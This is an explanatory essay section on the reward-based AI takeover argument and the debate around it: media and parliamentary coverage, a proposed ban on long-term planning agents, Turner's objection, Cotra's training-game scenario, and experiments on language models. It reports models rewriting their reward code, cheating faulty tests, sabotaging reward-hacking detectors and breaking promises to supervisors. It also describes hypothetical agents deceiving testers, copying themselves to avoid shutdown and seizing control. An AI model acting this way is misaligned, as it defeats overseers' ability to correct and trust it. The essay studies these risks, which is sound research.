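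The story also gained new errors as it spread. Motherboard's writer had compared the fear of AI to the fear of alien invaders, as a reason to be sceptical of both. Two days after Felton's article, Das (2022), in *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, attributed this comparison to the paper. The paper mentions aliens only to point out that an agent could make its reward a little safer by preparing for a possible war with them.

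Some of the first objections came from Slashdot readers. One, who had skimmed the paper, counted one equation, three lines of pseudocode and no supporting code or simulations. This reader thought the conclusion was obvious, since an AI far superior to people and free of all control would be dangerous. The paper has no experiments, but it offers an explanation of why the agent would want control of its reward, which doesn't follow from its being powerful.

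Another reader argued that an AI that wanted energy would leave Earth, because the sun gives off more than the AI could ever collect. This is a better objection, and it resembles the spaceship option from the debates about AIXI.

### The evidence to Parliament

On 25 January 2023 Osborne and Cohen were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI (official transcript, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The MPs began with questions about definitions, bias, policing and jobs, and Cohen didn't set out the takeover argument until about halfway through.

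Both witnesses used animals to explain what can go wrong with rewards. Osborne described a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then began pushing children into the river so it could rescue them. Cohen described a dog that learns tricks for treats until it finds the treat cupboard. He then gave an early version of the bear analogy he later used with Bengio, in which the bear takes the treats by force.

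The Paris dog was reward hacking, since people still controlled the steak but were rewarding the wrong thing. Cohen's animals, by contrast, get the treats without anyone's approval, and the bear is strong enough to make that dangerous. He told the MPs that an AI that could take control of its feedback would behave completely differently from one that had to please people to get it, even if both ran the same algorithm. He ended with the paper's point about competition for energy.

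Tracey Crouch, the MP who had asked about the risks, said Cohen seemed to be implying that they couldn't be mitigated. "No, it can," he replied. He explained that the danger came from AI that plans, and he didn't expect this outcome from AI that only makes predictions, such as a system that imitates people.

Cohen thought "AI" was the wrong thing to regulate. He suggested rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", which he considered much easier to define. The rules would apply to the algorithm that produces a system, so regulators wouldn't have to work out what was happening inside the system.

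Several MPs were doubtful. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said a much more intelligent system would avoid arousing suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might first copy itself to another machine. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic. Aaron Bell said it reminded him of the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen answered that experts had looked more closely at both worries and only the one about AI had survived.

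Katherine Fletcher expected trouble from an AI that didn't see itself as competing for resources. She asked whether regulation could make it aware that it needed electricity and maintenance, so that it would know it was "beholden to a higher master". Cohen doubted that anyone could write such a rule. He also said that a sufficiently advanced system would start to worry about power failures anyway, because they would threaten its goals. In the takeover argument, this worry is part of the problem because it gives the agent a reason to take control of the power supply.

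Bell also doubted that regulation could work, since it would have to be global and some people might ignore it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually kills everyone, and said there would be no race to reach it if everybody understood what it did.

The analogy depends heavily on the word "everybody". If dominance is worth 1 to a government and killing everyone is worth −100, pressing the button looks worthwhile to any government that puts the chance of disaster below about 1%. One such government would be enough to start the race, even if all the others accepted the danger.

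### How reporters covered the hearing

Most of the coverage led with extinction, and some of it with nuclear weapons. Osborne had called the bleak scenario realistic and said that advanced AI would threaten people as people had threatened the dodo, so the reporters weren't exaggerating his alarm. But his remark about nuclear weapons was conditional. He said that if everyone came to see advanced AI as a comparable danger, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks for governing it".

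The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* turned this into an unqualified claim by Osborne that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. It also attributed to Osborne a remark by Cohen about machines outfoxing people geopolitically. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* reported that Cohen had called for regulation like that of nuclear weapons, but he had proposed much narrower rules, aimed at one type of algorithm.

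Press coverage conveyed the warning better than the argument about reward. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* quotes The Telegraph's report that advanced AI could "take control of its own programming". Cohen had talked about an AI taking control of its *feedback*, which it could do without changing its code.

*Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, describes the basic fear as an AI that "begins to decide for itself what it wants to do", and compares such an AI to the murderous computers in *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This description doesn't fit Cohen's agent, which takes control because that is the best way to do what it is already programmed to do.

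Computer Weekly concentrated on Osborne's complaint that technology companies were abandoning safeguards to keep up with their competitors, rather than on extinction. In March, The Straight Dope's *What are the chances artificial intelligence will destroy humanity?* (2023), a follow-up in a popular question-and-answer column, addressed the argument itself. A reader had written that the column couldn't dismiss Cohen's predictions as unfalsifiable and should address his reasoning. The columnist began by insisting that "Cohen isn't offering evidence". MPs had heard analogies and a conclusion at the hearing, which would not help them much in judging the assumptions connecting the two.

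The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), lists twelve challenges for policy. It introduces the last, the "existential challenge", with the words "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life". The MPs quoted Cohen on the button on Mars and cited Osborne on nuclear weapons. They also quoted Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, who thought that concentrating on AI as capable as people left no room for discussing anything else. Their discussion leaves out the rest of the argument about reward, including the dog and the bear.

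The committee's recommendations did not include Cohen's idea of rules for long-term planning agents. The MPs wanted the government to address all twelve challenges and to speed up its work on regulation, but they were unconvinced that anyone could achieve a pause in AI development. They also described AI as a tool that people instruct and whose output they use, which fits a system that makes predictions but not the kind of agent that worried Cohen.

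### A proposed ban in *Science*

Before the inquiry ended, Cohen developed his idea into a full proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which *Science* published on 5 April 2024. He wrote it with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. The article proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

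It begins with a short version of the reward argument. If people tell an advanced system to maximize its reward and later withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take them "out of the loop, if it has the opportunity". That final condition covers much of what the 2022 paper assumes the agent can do.

Cohen and colleagues then extend the claim to long-term planning agents in general. Any such agent may have a reason to deceive people who could interfere with its plans, or to escape their control. The proposal therefore depends less on the reward button. A critic who denied that AI systems care about reward would still have to explain why a planner with some other distant goal would let people stop it.

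The proposed ban covers building these agents, not just using them, because Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Cohen had similarly told the MPs that a series of tests wouldn't help much against something truly catastrophic. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), which cites the article, compares this to how people behave in job interviews. It adds that an agent might also behave well until a fixed date, by which time its owners would have put it to use.

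The strength of this reasoning depends on how reliably an agent can spot a test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize power if it could do so safely, and the agent then passes 50 tests. Suppose also that a dangerous agent fails any test it doesn't recognise, and that a harmless one always passes.

| Share of tests a dangerous agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 50 | Regulator's estimate of the danger afterwards |
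| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Testing works well against the first agent but is almost useless against the other two. The case for a ban is therefore stronger for agents that hardly ever mistake a test for the real world than for less capable ones that sometimes do. But if a dangerous agent can hide its ability to recognise tests, a regulator can't easily tell which kind it has.

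A regulator can avoid that problem by controlling computing resources, because it can count computers before the agent exists. It would still have to decide how much computing power makes an agent "sufficiently capable", and the experiment that would settle this is too dangerous to run. The limit would also go out of date as developers learned to build the same agent with less computing power.

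## The objection that training does not produce reward maximizers

In July 2022, a month before the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne appeared, Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner 2022), an essay that rejects the first step of the takeover argument. When he wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, Turner by his own account still believed that trained agents try to maximize reward. The essay argues that reward changes an agent during training, but that the trained agent need not have reward as its goal.

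Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such a person would give up actual pizza to get the pleasure of eating it. Turner thinks today's training methods will probably not produce agents motivated mainly by reward.

### What one reward does to a network

The essay is about *policy-gradient* training, a family of methods that developers have used on both game-playing programs and language models. The agent is a neural network that takes in a situation and gives each possible action a probability. After the agent acts, a separate training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The simplest version, called REINFORCE, changes them by

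$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action *a* it took in situation *s*. The gradient, written ∇, is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that action more likely. The reward *r* and a fixed learning rate α scale this change.

Suppose a robot sees some trash and could put it in the can, walk past it, or press its own reward button. It gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. It puts the trash in the can, and a person sends a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5. These figures are invented, and the update below changes the scores directly to keep the arithmetic short.

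| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the trash in the can | 50% | +0.25 | 62.2% |
| Walk past | 49.9% | −0.2495 | 37.7% |
| Press the button | 0.1% | −0.0005 | 0.097% |

A reward of 2 would have raised the first probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have changed nothing. The robot didn't need to know about the reward, which is a number in the training program's formula and, in this set-up, never an input to the network.

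In a real network, the scores come from many internal steps, such as recognising trash and planning a route to the can. The update adjusts those steps so that the robot will act similarly in similar situations. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He originally wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it, but he withdrew the claim in November 2022 because it isn't true in general.

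The table also shows why an agent that never tries wireheading may never learn to do it. Pressing the button might have given the maximum reward forever, but the formula uses only the reward for the action the robot took, and the probability of pressing the button fell slightly.

But if the robot pressed the button even once and received a reward of 10, the probability of pressing it again would jump from 0.1% to about 64%. Turner acknowledges this danger and says that people should keep the button away from an AI until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, just as they should keep cocaine out of a crib. Even at a constant 0.1% per step, the robot would have a 63% chance of pressing the button at least once in 1,000 steps.

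Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which would include wireheading, but only if the learner explores thoroughly. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, their own learning would make them cross the world for drugs they had never taken.

AIXI doesn't need to explore in this way, because it compares all its possible actions by the reward it *predicts* from them. That is how it could choose an untried lever in the earlier example. Turner agrees that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. But he doesn't think real training produces anything that approaches AIXI.

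In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the world to plan. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, since the 2022 paper is mainly about agents that plan with a learned model.

### A robot that understands the button

A clever robot might work out that the button produces reward without ever having pressed it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and asking again why the robot would want it. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press it again. But training has made the robot care about putting trash away, and it can see that a robot obsessed with the button would leave the trash where it was, so it decides not to press the button.

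Dewey attributed the same reasoning to his O-maximizer, which judges a change to itself by its current goals. Turner's robot also has a goal other than reward, which Hutter's drug analogy lacked.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce agents that want high reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people don't make that their goal. Turner adds that training selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours pursuing the reward, the goal and red objects equally. If a robot learns to put away trash in a blue room, the blue walls also accompany its reward, but people don't expect it to put trash away for the sake of the walls.

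Turner acknowledges that reward, unlike blue walls, is present in every training task. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might reinforce its thoughts about reward, while only the mazes reinforce its maze-solving habits. He also thinks that some people value reward for its own sake, and guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He expects AI systems to have similar motives but thinks they will be secondary.

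The essay's reassurance has a more serious limit. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking. The AI would then take the button without pressing it, and people would still lose control of it.

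### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (December 2022), Sam Ringer, who had previously misunderstood how reinforcement learning works, restated part of Turner's argument in plainer language. People often explain reinforcement learning by saying that a dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer instead compares it to selective breeding, in which someone asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command even though none of them has ever had a biscuit.

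Ringer also describes training as it might seem to a conscious model. It wakes up with no memories, acts in an environment for a while and suddenly loses consciousness. Then it wakes again, slightly altered and unaware that anyone has scored it.

This way of thinking helps explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun, a real counterpart to Cohen's example of the star. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. Going right and going to the coin had earned identical rewards in training, so either habit could have developed. Ringer had at first pictured an agent that wanted the coin and then mysteriously changed its mind.

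Ringer doesn't conclude that trained systems are safe. People may reward deception because it fooled them, and training will then make it more common. Training may also happen to produce a system with an internal goal that closely matches the reward, and such a system could deceive people to achieve that goal. Ringer still thought an AI might scheme for a high score, but no longer thought it certain.

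The comparison with breeding is flawed. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one network in a calculated direction, which is much more efficient than killing the failures and breeding from the survivors. Designers can also choose to show an agent its rewards as it works, so that it receives them as an animal in training receives a biscuit. An agent that has to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from its score needs to see that score.

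### Cohen's reply

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a 2022 essay for a prize contest on AI risk, Cohen used this kind of game to answer the objection. He had asked his critics on Twitter how an agent could play the first round of an unfamiliar game competently without testing ideas about where reward comes from. They said it could do what people do: start with some idea of what usually counts as success and adjust it for the game. Cohen replied that if reward measures success, looking for the source of success and looking for the source of reward are the same behaviour.

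On Hear This Idea, he suggested dropping the word "reward", since the argument doesn't depend on it. An agent that has to learn its goal must treat *some* observation as evidence about that goal. For a chatbot, that observation might be a user saying "perfect, that's great". Those words have to reach the chatbot through something physical, such as a microphone, so a capable enough chatbot could interfere with what the microphone picks up.

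Cohen also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect reward far better than any person, in all sorts of settings, without trying to. He again makes an exception for narrow tasks such as chess, and he thinks it makes no difference whether one says that a chess program wants to win or that it believes reward comes from winning.

In his essay, he used deliberately optimistic estimates. He gave a 10% chance that his first assumption, about how well agents form hypotheses, would fail for at least 5% of the extremely advanced agents that careless developers might run. After he included the other ways people might survive, the chance of an existential catastrophe was still at least 39%.

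He answered the comparison with evolution separately. Evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced people eager to use them. A training program with a model of the world can simulate a case, such as a world with sperm banks, and adjust the agent for it in advance. This weakens Turner's point about exploration. If the model predicts that pressing the button brings a reward of 10, an imagined press can change the probabilities just as much as a real one. But the model would have to predict the reward correctly, and the training would have to include such cases.

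Cohen was less convincing when he criticized Turner and Pope's account of human goals. He took them to be claiming that these goals come only from reinforcement learning, and objected that people feel attracted to others before they have any romantic experience. A commenter pointed out that their theory also includes inborn reward circuits and a second kind of learning, based on prediction. Cohen still had a reason to distrust the comparison between people and machines, because the more that other things shape human goals, the less we can learn from people's behaviour about a machine whose goals come mainly from reward.

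The same commenter thought Cohen had missed the real disagreement. In the commenter's example, a monk can correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to walk into the White House, anyone could predict his arrest without knowing why he had gone there. Cohen argued that an agent that revises its idea of success to fit its rewards, and then pursues success, is deliberately maximizing reward, whatever its reasons.

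That is true in a game, where the score defines success. It is less clear when the score is evidence about something else. A student may study old exam marks to learn what a teacher values without wanting to break into the school's records and change them. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats reward roughly this way. Cohen's argument that learning about a goal leads to tampering also requires the agent to take the proximal model seriously, that is, to suspect that the marks themselves might be the goal.

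Cohen argues that his critics have shown that an agent will consider the distal model, but mistakenly think they have shown it will consider nothing else. The two sides differ over how settled a capable agent's goals will be. Turner's robot already cares about trash, and has no more reason to experiment with the button than a contented parent has to experiment with heroin. Cohen's agent is still working out what it is supposed to do, and treats the score as its best evidence. Cohen thinks an agent that stopped trying to work this out would be bad at new tasks. But an agent could remain curious about *how* to do well at each task and still have firm views about what lies outside the task, as most people do when they play a game.

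### When graders make mistakes

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the long report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) in the same month as Turner's essay. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, using people's judgments as the main source of reward. Alex learns a great deal about its training, including the psychology of the people who grade it.

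Turner had argued that training can't distinguish between wanting reward and wanting whatever always accompanies it. Cotra's report describes how these two goals can lead to different behavior. Graders have biases and make mistakes, so a model sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". If the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, the report's hypothetical model, Alex would have gotten more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the sun. An honest model can at best match one that plays the training game, and only if its trainers have removed every opportunity to gain from dishonesty.

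Even a small advantage in reward can be enough. Suppose a model starts by aiming at what the user wants 90% of the time and at what the grader will approve 10% of the time. If both approaches always earn the same reward, the updates don't favour either on average. But suppose that, because the grader makes mistakes, aiming at what the user wants earns a reward of 1 on 90% of tasks, and aiming at approval earns it on 95%. With the formula and learning rate from the robot example, and if every update has its average effect, the model will aim at approval half the time after about 270 updates. If it had started by aiming at approval 0.1% of the time, it would need about 20,000 updates.

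The calculation partly supports both Turner and Cotra. As Turner says, a way of thinking that a model almost never uses gets very little reinforcement. But as Cotra argues, it can start out rare and still become common if it keeps producing slightly more reward. How rare it is at the start matters a lot for language models, because they are trained on text about graders and rewards before they are trained with rewards. Turner noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet tried to analyse the effects of this earlier training.

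Some people told Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so that training would settle on it even when it earned slightly less reward. She thought this was dangerous to rely on, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a model that could transform the world, yet happen to be too weak to push that model from honesty to a strategy that earned more.

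A model that pleases its graders might not try to seize a reward button, because it could learn many habits, such as flattering people and hiding mistakes, without a single goal behind them. Cotra considers several things that "maximizing reward" might mean to Alex. If it cares about the number in Magma's records, it could capture the data centre and edit them. If it cares about people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people *believing* that it does good work, it could control everything they see. She expects that each of these goals would favour taking control once Alex was powerful enough.

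Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. Training might leave Alex with a jumble of alien motives, as evolution left people wanting money and companionship. Alex would still be freer to pursue them if people couldn't retrain it or switch it off. Pope's footnote about the button relies on the same reasoning. Punishing a failed takeover attempt might not help, because it could teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

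Cotra thought a takeover was more likely than not under three simplifying assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and the companies take only basic precautions. She made the first and third assumptions to explore what would happen if nobody tried specifically to prevent a takeover, and didn't claim they were true.

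### Bengio's slides and Bostrom's book

Turner later came across the 2022 paper in a talk by Yoshua Bengio at an AI alignment workshop. By Turner's account, Bengio claimed that trained agents will by default maximize reward even in situations unlike their training, and cited the paper on the next slide. Turner challenged him during questions and found him "incredulous that I disagreed". They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the 2022 essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too.

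Turner described the paper as a very strong version of the idea that agents will maximize reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. This isn't quite fair, since the paper lists its assumptions and names agents that would violate them. Another reader wondered whether he and Bengio had misunderstood each other, with Bengio talking about what the training process searches for and Turner about what the resulting agent wants. Turner didn't think so, though he said Bengio had later seemed to retreat from the claim in a way that didn't fit the slides. Turner was worried because Bengio has a lot of influence on AI policy. The 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and others still assumes an agent that maximizes expected reward.

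Turner extended his criticism to the older literature in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024). He argued that early texts such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made crucial errors about reinforcement learning that sent researchers in the wrong direction. Bostrom had connected reinforcement learning with wireheading in a statement that Turner called nonsense.

Some readers defended Bostrom by pointing out that he specifies in *Superintelligence* which kinds of algorithm he means, and that REINFORCE isn't one of them. When he wrote the book, the standard examples were methods that learn to estimate future reward and choose actions by those estimates, which are closer to what he described. Others objected that programs such as AlphaGo search through possible moves for the best result while they play, and that future systems may do more of this. Turner agreed with a number of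 these points and repeated that AIXI does maximize reward, in theory. His criticism is therefore stronger against people who think that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers *by definition* than against people who expect developers to build planners.

One supporter's changes of mind show how easily readers can draw too strong a conclusion from the essay. Olli Järviniemi wrote a glowing review of it, retracted the review, and then withdrew the retraction. Järviniemi still agreed with Turner that nobody should take reward-seeking for granted, but thought the review had made it too easy to conclude that reward-seeking was *unlikely*, and now thought some forms of it were very likely.

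### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Turner changed his forecast but kept his main claim. He came to think that the most important AI systems would be language models with tools, and he became less committed to predicting which motives training would build into an agent. In December 2025 he still argued that a model that finds an unintended way to pass a test isn't necessarily seeking reward for its own sake.

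Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as the brain does, takes a position between Turner's and Cohen's. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, considers agents that Turner's 2023 note leaves out, those that plan with a model of the world. Such an agent compares plans using a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good each plan is, rather than the reward itself. Training pushes the estimate towards the actual reward, but only for things the agent has tried.

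For example, suppose an agent's value function rates an addictive drug at −5, but the drug would bring a reward of 10. If one dose moves the rating halfway to the reward, the new rating is 2.5, and the agent now likes the drug. But it won't take the first dose while the rating is −5, so the mistaken rating can last indefinitely. Byrnes points out that people even act to protect such ratings, as when an alcoholic takes a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

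Byrnes agrees with Turner that a planner can refuse to wirehead. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because an agent that protects its present motives from its own reward function may protect them from its programmers too. He also expects continued training to make an agent's motives fit the reward too well. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent may learn that kidnapping people's families is a good way to get good feedback. Stopping training early might prevent this, but it would leave the agent with whatever half-formed motives it had at the time, and Byrnes says he has no neat solution.

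The nonprofit Redwood Research takes reward-seeking more seriously as a likely result of training. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats reward-seeking as one case of a wider category, in which a model seeks whatever makes training favour its behaviour. Such a goal is useful in every task, so training may reinforce it more often than a habit that helps with only some tasks. Turner had allowed for this effect in 2022, when he considered an agent that learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets.

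Redwood Research compares such a model with a *schemer*, which behaves well in training only to serve some other long-term goal. Both would get high scores, but the schemer also has to keep checking whether good behaviour is still the best way to reach its real goal, and during training it always is. Redwood Research suggests that the unused part of this reasoning might disappear or never develop, leaving a model that simply seeks the score. If that is right, broad training could produce something close to the agent in the takeover argument, even though the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require it.

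## What experiments on language models show about reward-seeking

Turner and Cohen disagree about what training produces, and experiments on trained models can test parts of both views. The results are easy to misread because they concern three kinds of behaviour. A model may exploit a faulty test, for instance by writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. It may change the code, grades or records that determine its score. Or it may seek power over people so that they can't take its reward away, as in the last step of the takeover argument.

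Models often exploit faulty tests, and in several cases they have altered the reward process. None of the experiments or incidents reported by late 2026 clearly shows a model seeking power to protect its future reward.

### Changing the score directly

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues, most at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with the easiest. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by marking unfinished work as complete on a checklist. Then they gave it a task it had never trained on, with access to a mock-up of the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed tests that might have revealed this. A comparison model that had not trained on the earlier tasks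 never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

The trained model tampered at a rate of about one in 730. At that rate, the comparison model would have tampered about 137 times, so the earlier training made a difference. The result complicates Turner's point about exploration, because the trained model tampered without having been rewarded for it. But it may only have learned a loose habit of editing whatever kept it from a good score, which isn't the same as having reward as its goal.

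*Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) found tampering to be far more common, though it studied small game-playing agents rather than language models. The agents' reward had an upper limit and depended on keeping an internal need satisfied. In one puzzle, where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved it. When the agents also had an action that tampered with the reward, only 2 of 80 runs did. In another puzzle, all 20 runs produced an agent that solved it without the tampering action, and none of the 20 runs with the action did, although the researchers had expected six to.

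So a limit on reward doesn't keep an agent on its task. But agents that choose from only a few actions soon try tampering by chance, and training then reinforces it. Turner thinks wireheading could develop this way, which doesn't require an agent to predict reward and pursue it.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, an opportunity that was almost as easy to find. They trained the models for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, the method in Turner's essay. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence.

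| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines its reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No | An outside measure of quality |
| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The model grades its own work in both the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, which differ only in that the grade counts toward its reward in Selfgrade. Any extra inflation there must therefore come from the model's control over its reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with a quality of 0.20 in the Control condition. Its grades exceeded the true quality by about 0.92. The excess was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the excess in Selfgrade. Inflation was much smaller on film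 reviews, at about 0.20, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting also prove that a reward maximizer will prefer tampering at any discount factor if tampering is always available and always brings the maximum reward, and honest work never does. The proof leaves out everything that made the earlier calculations difficult, such as the risk of failure and the people who might object. The trained models didn't need to reason this way. High grades brought high rewards, so REINFORCE made high grades more likely.

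### When cheating spreads

Exploiting a faulty test is much more common than tampering. The benchmark ImpossibleBench sets coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so every pass involves cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how such behaviour begins, reports that leading models have reached cheating rates of 76% on the benchmark's realistic versions.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and went along with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking,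 it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

The sabotage looks like an attempt to protect the cheating, which would resemble the behaviour the takeover argument predicts. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating, while most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model may instead have misbehaved because it had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad characters, an association that the permission broke. This result isn't conclusive, because a model with permission to cheat also has less reason to avoid detection. However, the model also went along with malicious requests, which did nothing for its reward, so a wish to protect reward can't explain everything it did.

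*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the main result with a simple open-source set-up. Cheating again increased misaligned behaviour, while permission to cheat and training on tests that the model couldn't cheat both reduced it. The researchers also tried to prevent the misalignment by first fine-tuning the model on invented documents, which is supposed to change what a model believes. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had accepted the new belief, but cheating still made it misaligned.

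### Whose preferences does a model follow?

Counting how often a model cheats doesn't reveal its aims. When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader gives the same answers as one that aims to do the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these aims by changing what models believed about their grader. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

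The experiment used two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to computer code with single quotation marks, while users prefer double ones. The second copy's documents reverse this. The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether a program works. If the first copy then writes single quotation marks and the second writes double ones, both are following the grader.

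The experiment only works if the two parties have different preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The documents also never show an AI choosing a style, so a model can't copy a choice it has read about.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please OpenAI's leadership, and one to please users. The method correctly identified the first two. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

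They then examined four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that concentrated on ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run, whether it was set against users, the company's leadership or an invented EU law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at remembering documents, since that should have affected every pairing.

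The same method worked on honesty. To get the access it needs for one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | If it believes the grader rewards finishing | If it believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
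| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it saw any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9%. This suggests that the model would behave honestly if it thought honesty scored well. A second task, about falsifying safety records, produced a similar pattern.

Finally, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with faulty tests until they cheated regularly. When the documents swapped the grader's preference between two ways of building a list, the original gpt-oss-120b changed its style by 33 percentage points on average, while the version that had learned to cheat changed by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention the cheats these models had learned, so a memorized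 trick can't explain the change in coding style.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce more than a collection of fixed habits, but it has clear limits. It measures how far beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but a model might please the grader to serve some other goal, such as avoiding retraining. The increase during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. An untested influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might outweigh the grader. In *Shallow Beliefs*, invented documents changed beliefs only superficially, so the method may not always change beliefs as intended.

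### Thinking about the grader

Before these experiments, OpenAI had noticed that the model reasoned more about grading and oversight as the same training run went on. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the model's written reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as given. It became more common in tests of both ability and good behaviour. In the tests of good behaviour, the model remarked that it was in such a test in 2% of cases at first and 20.6% later. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming rose in one test where the length stayed about the same.

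The model didn't misbehave more to match. In a test that let it give a safety board false copies of its private answers, misbehaviour ended up about as common as at the start. Successful cheating remained very rare in training, and the model showed no misalignment on two of the tests from Anthropic's study. So a model can think a great deal about its grader without showing the broader misbehaviour that Anthropic found.

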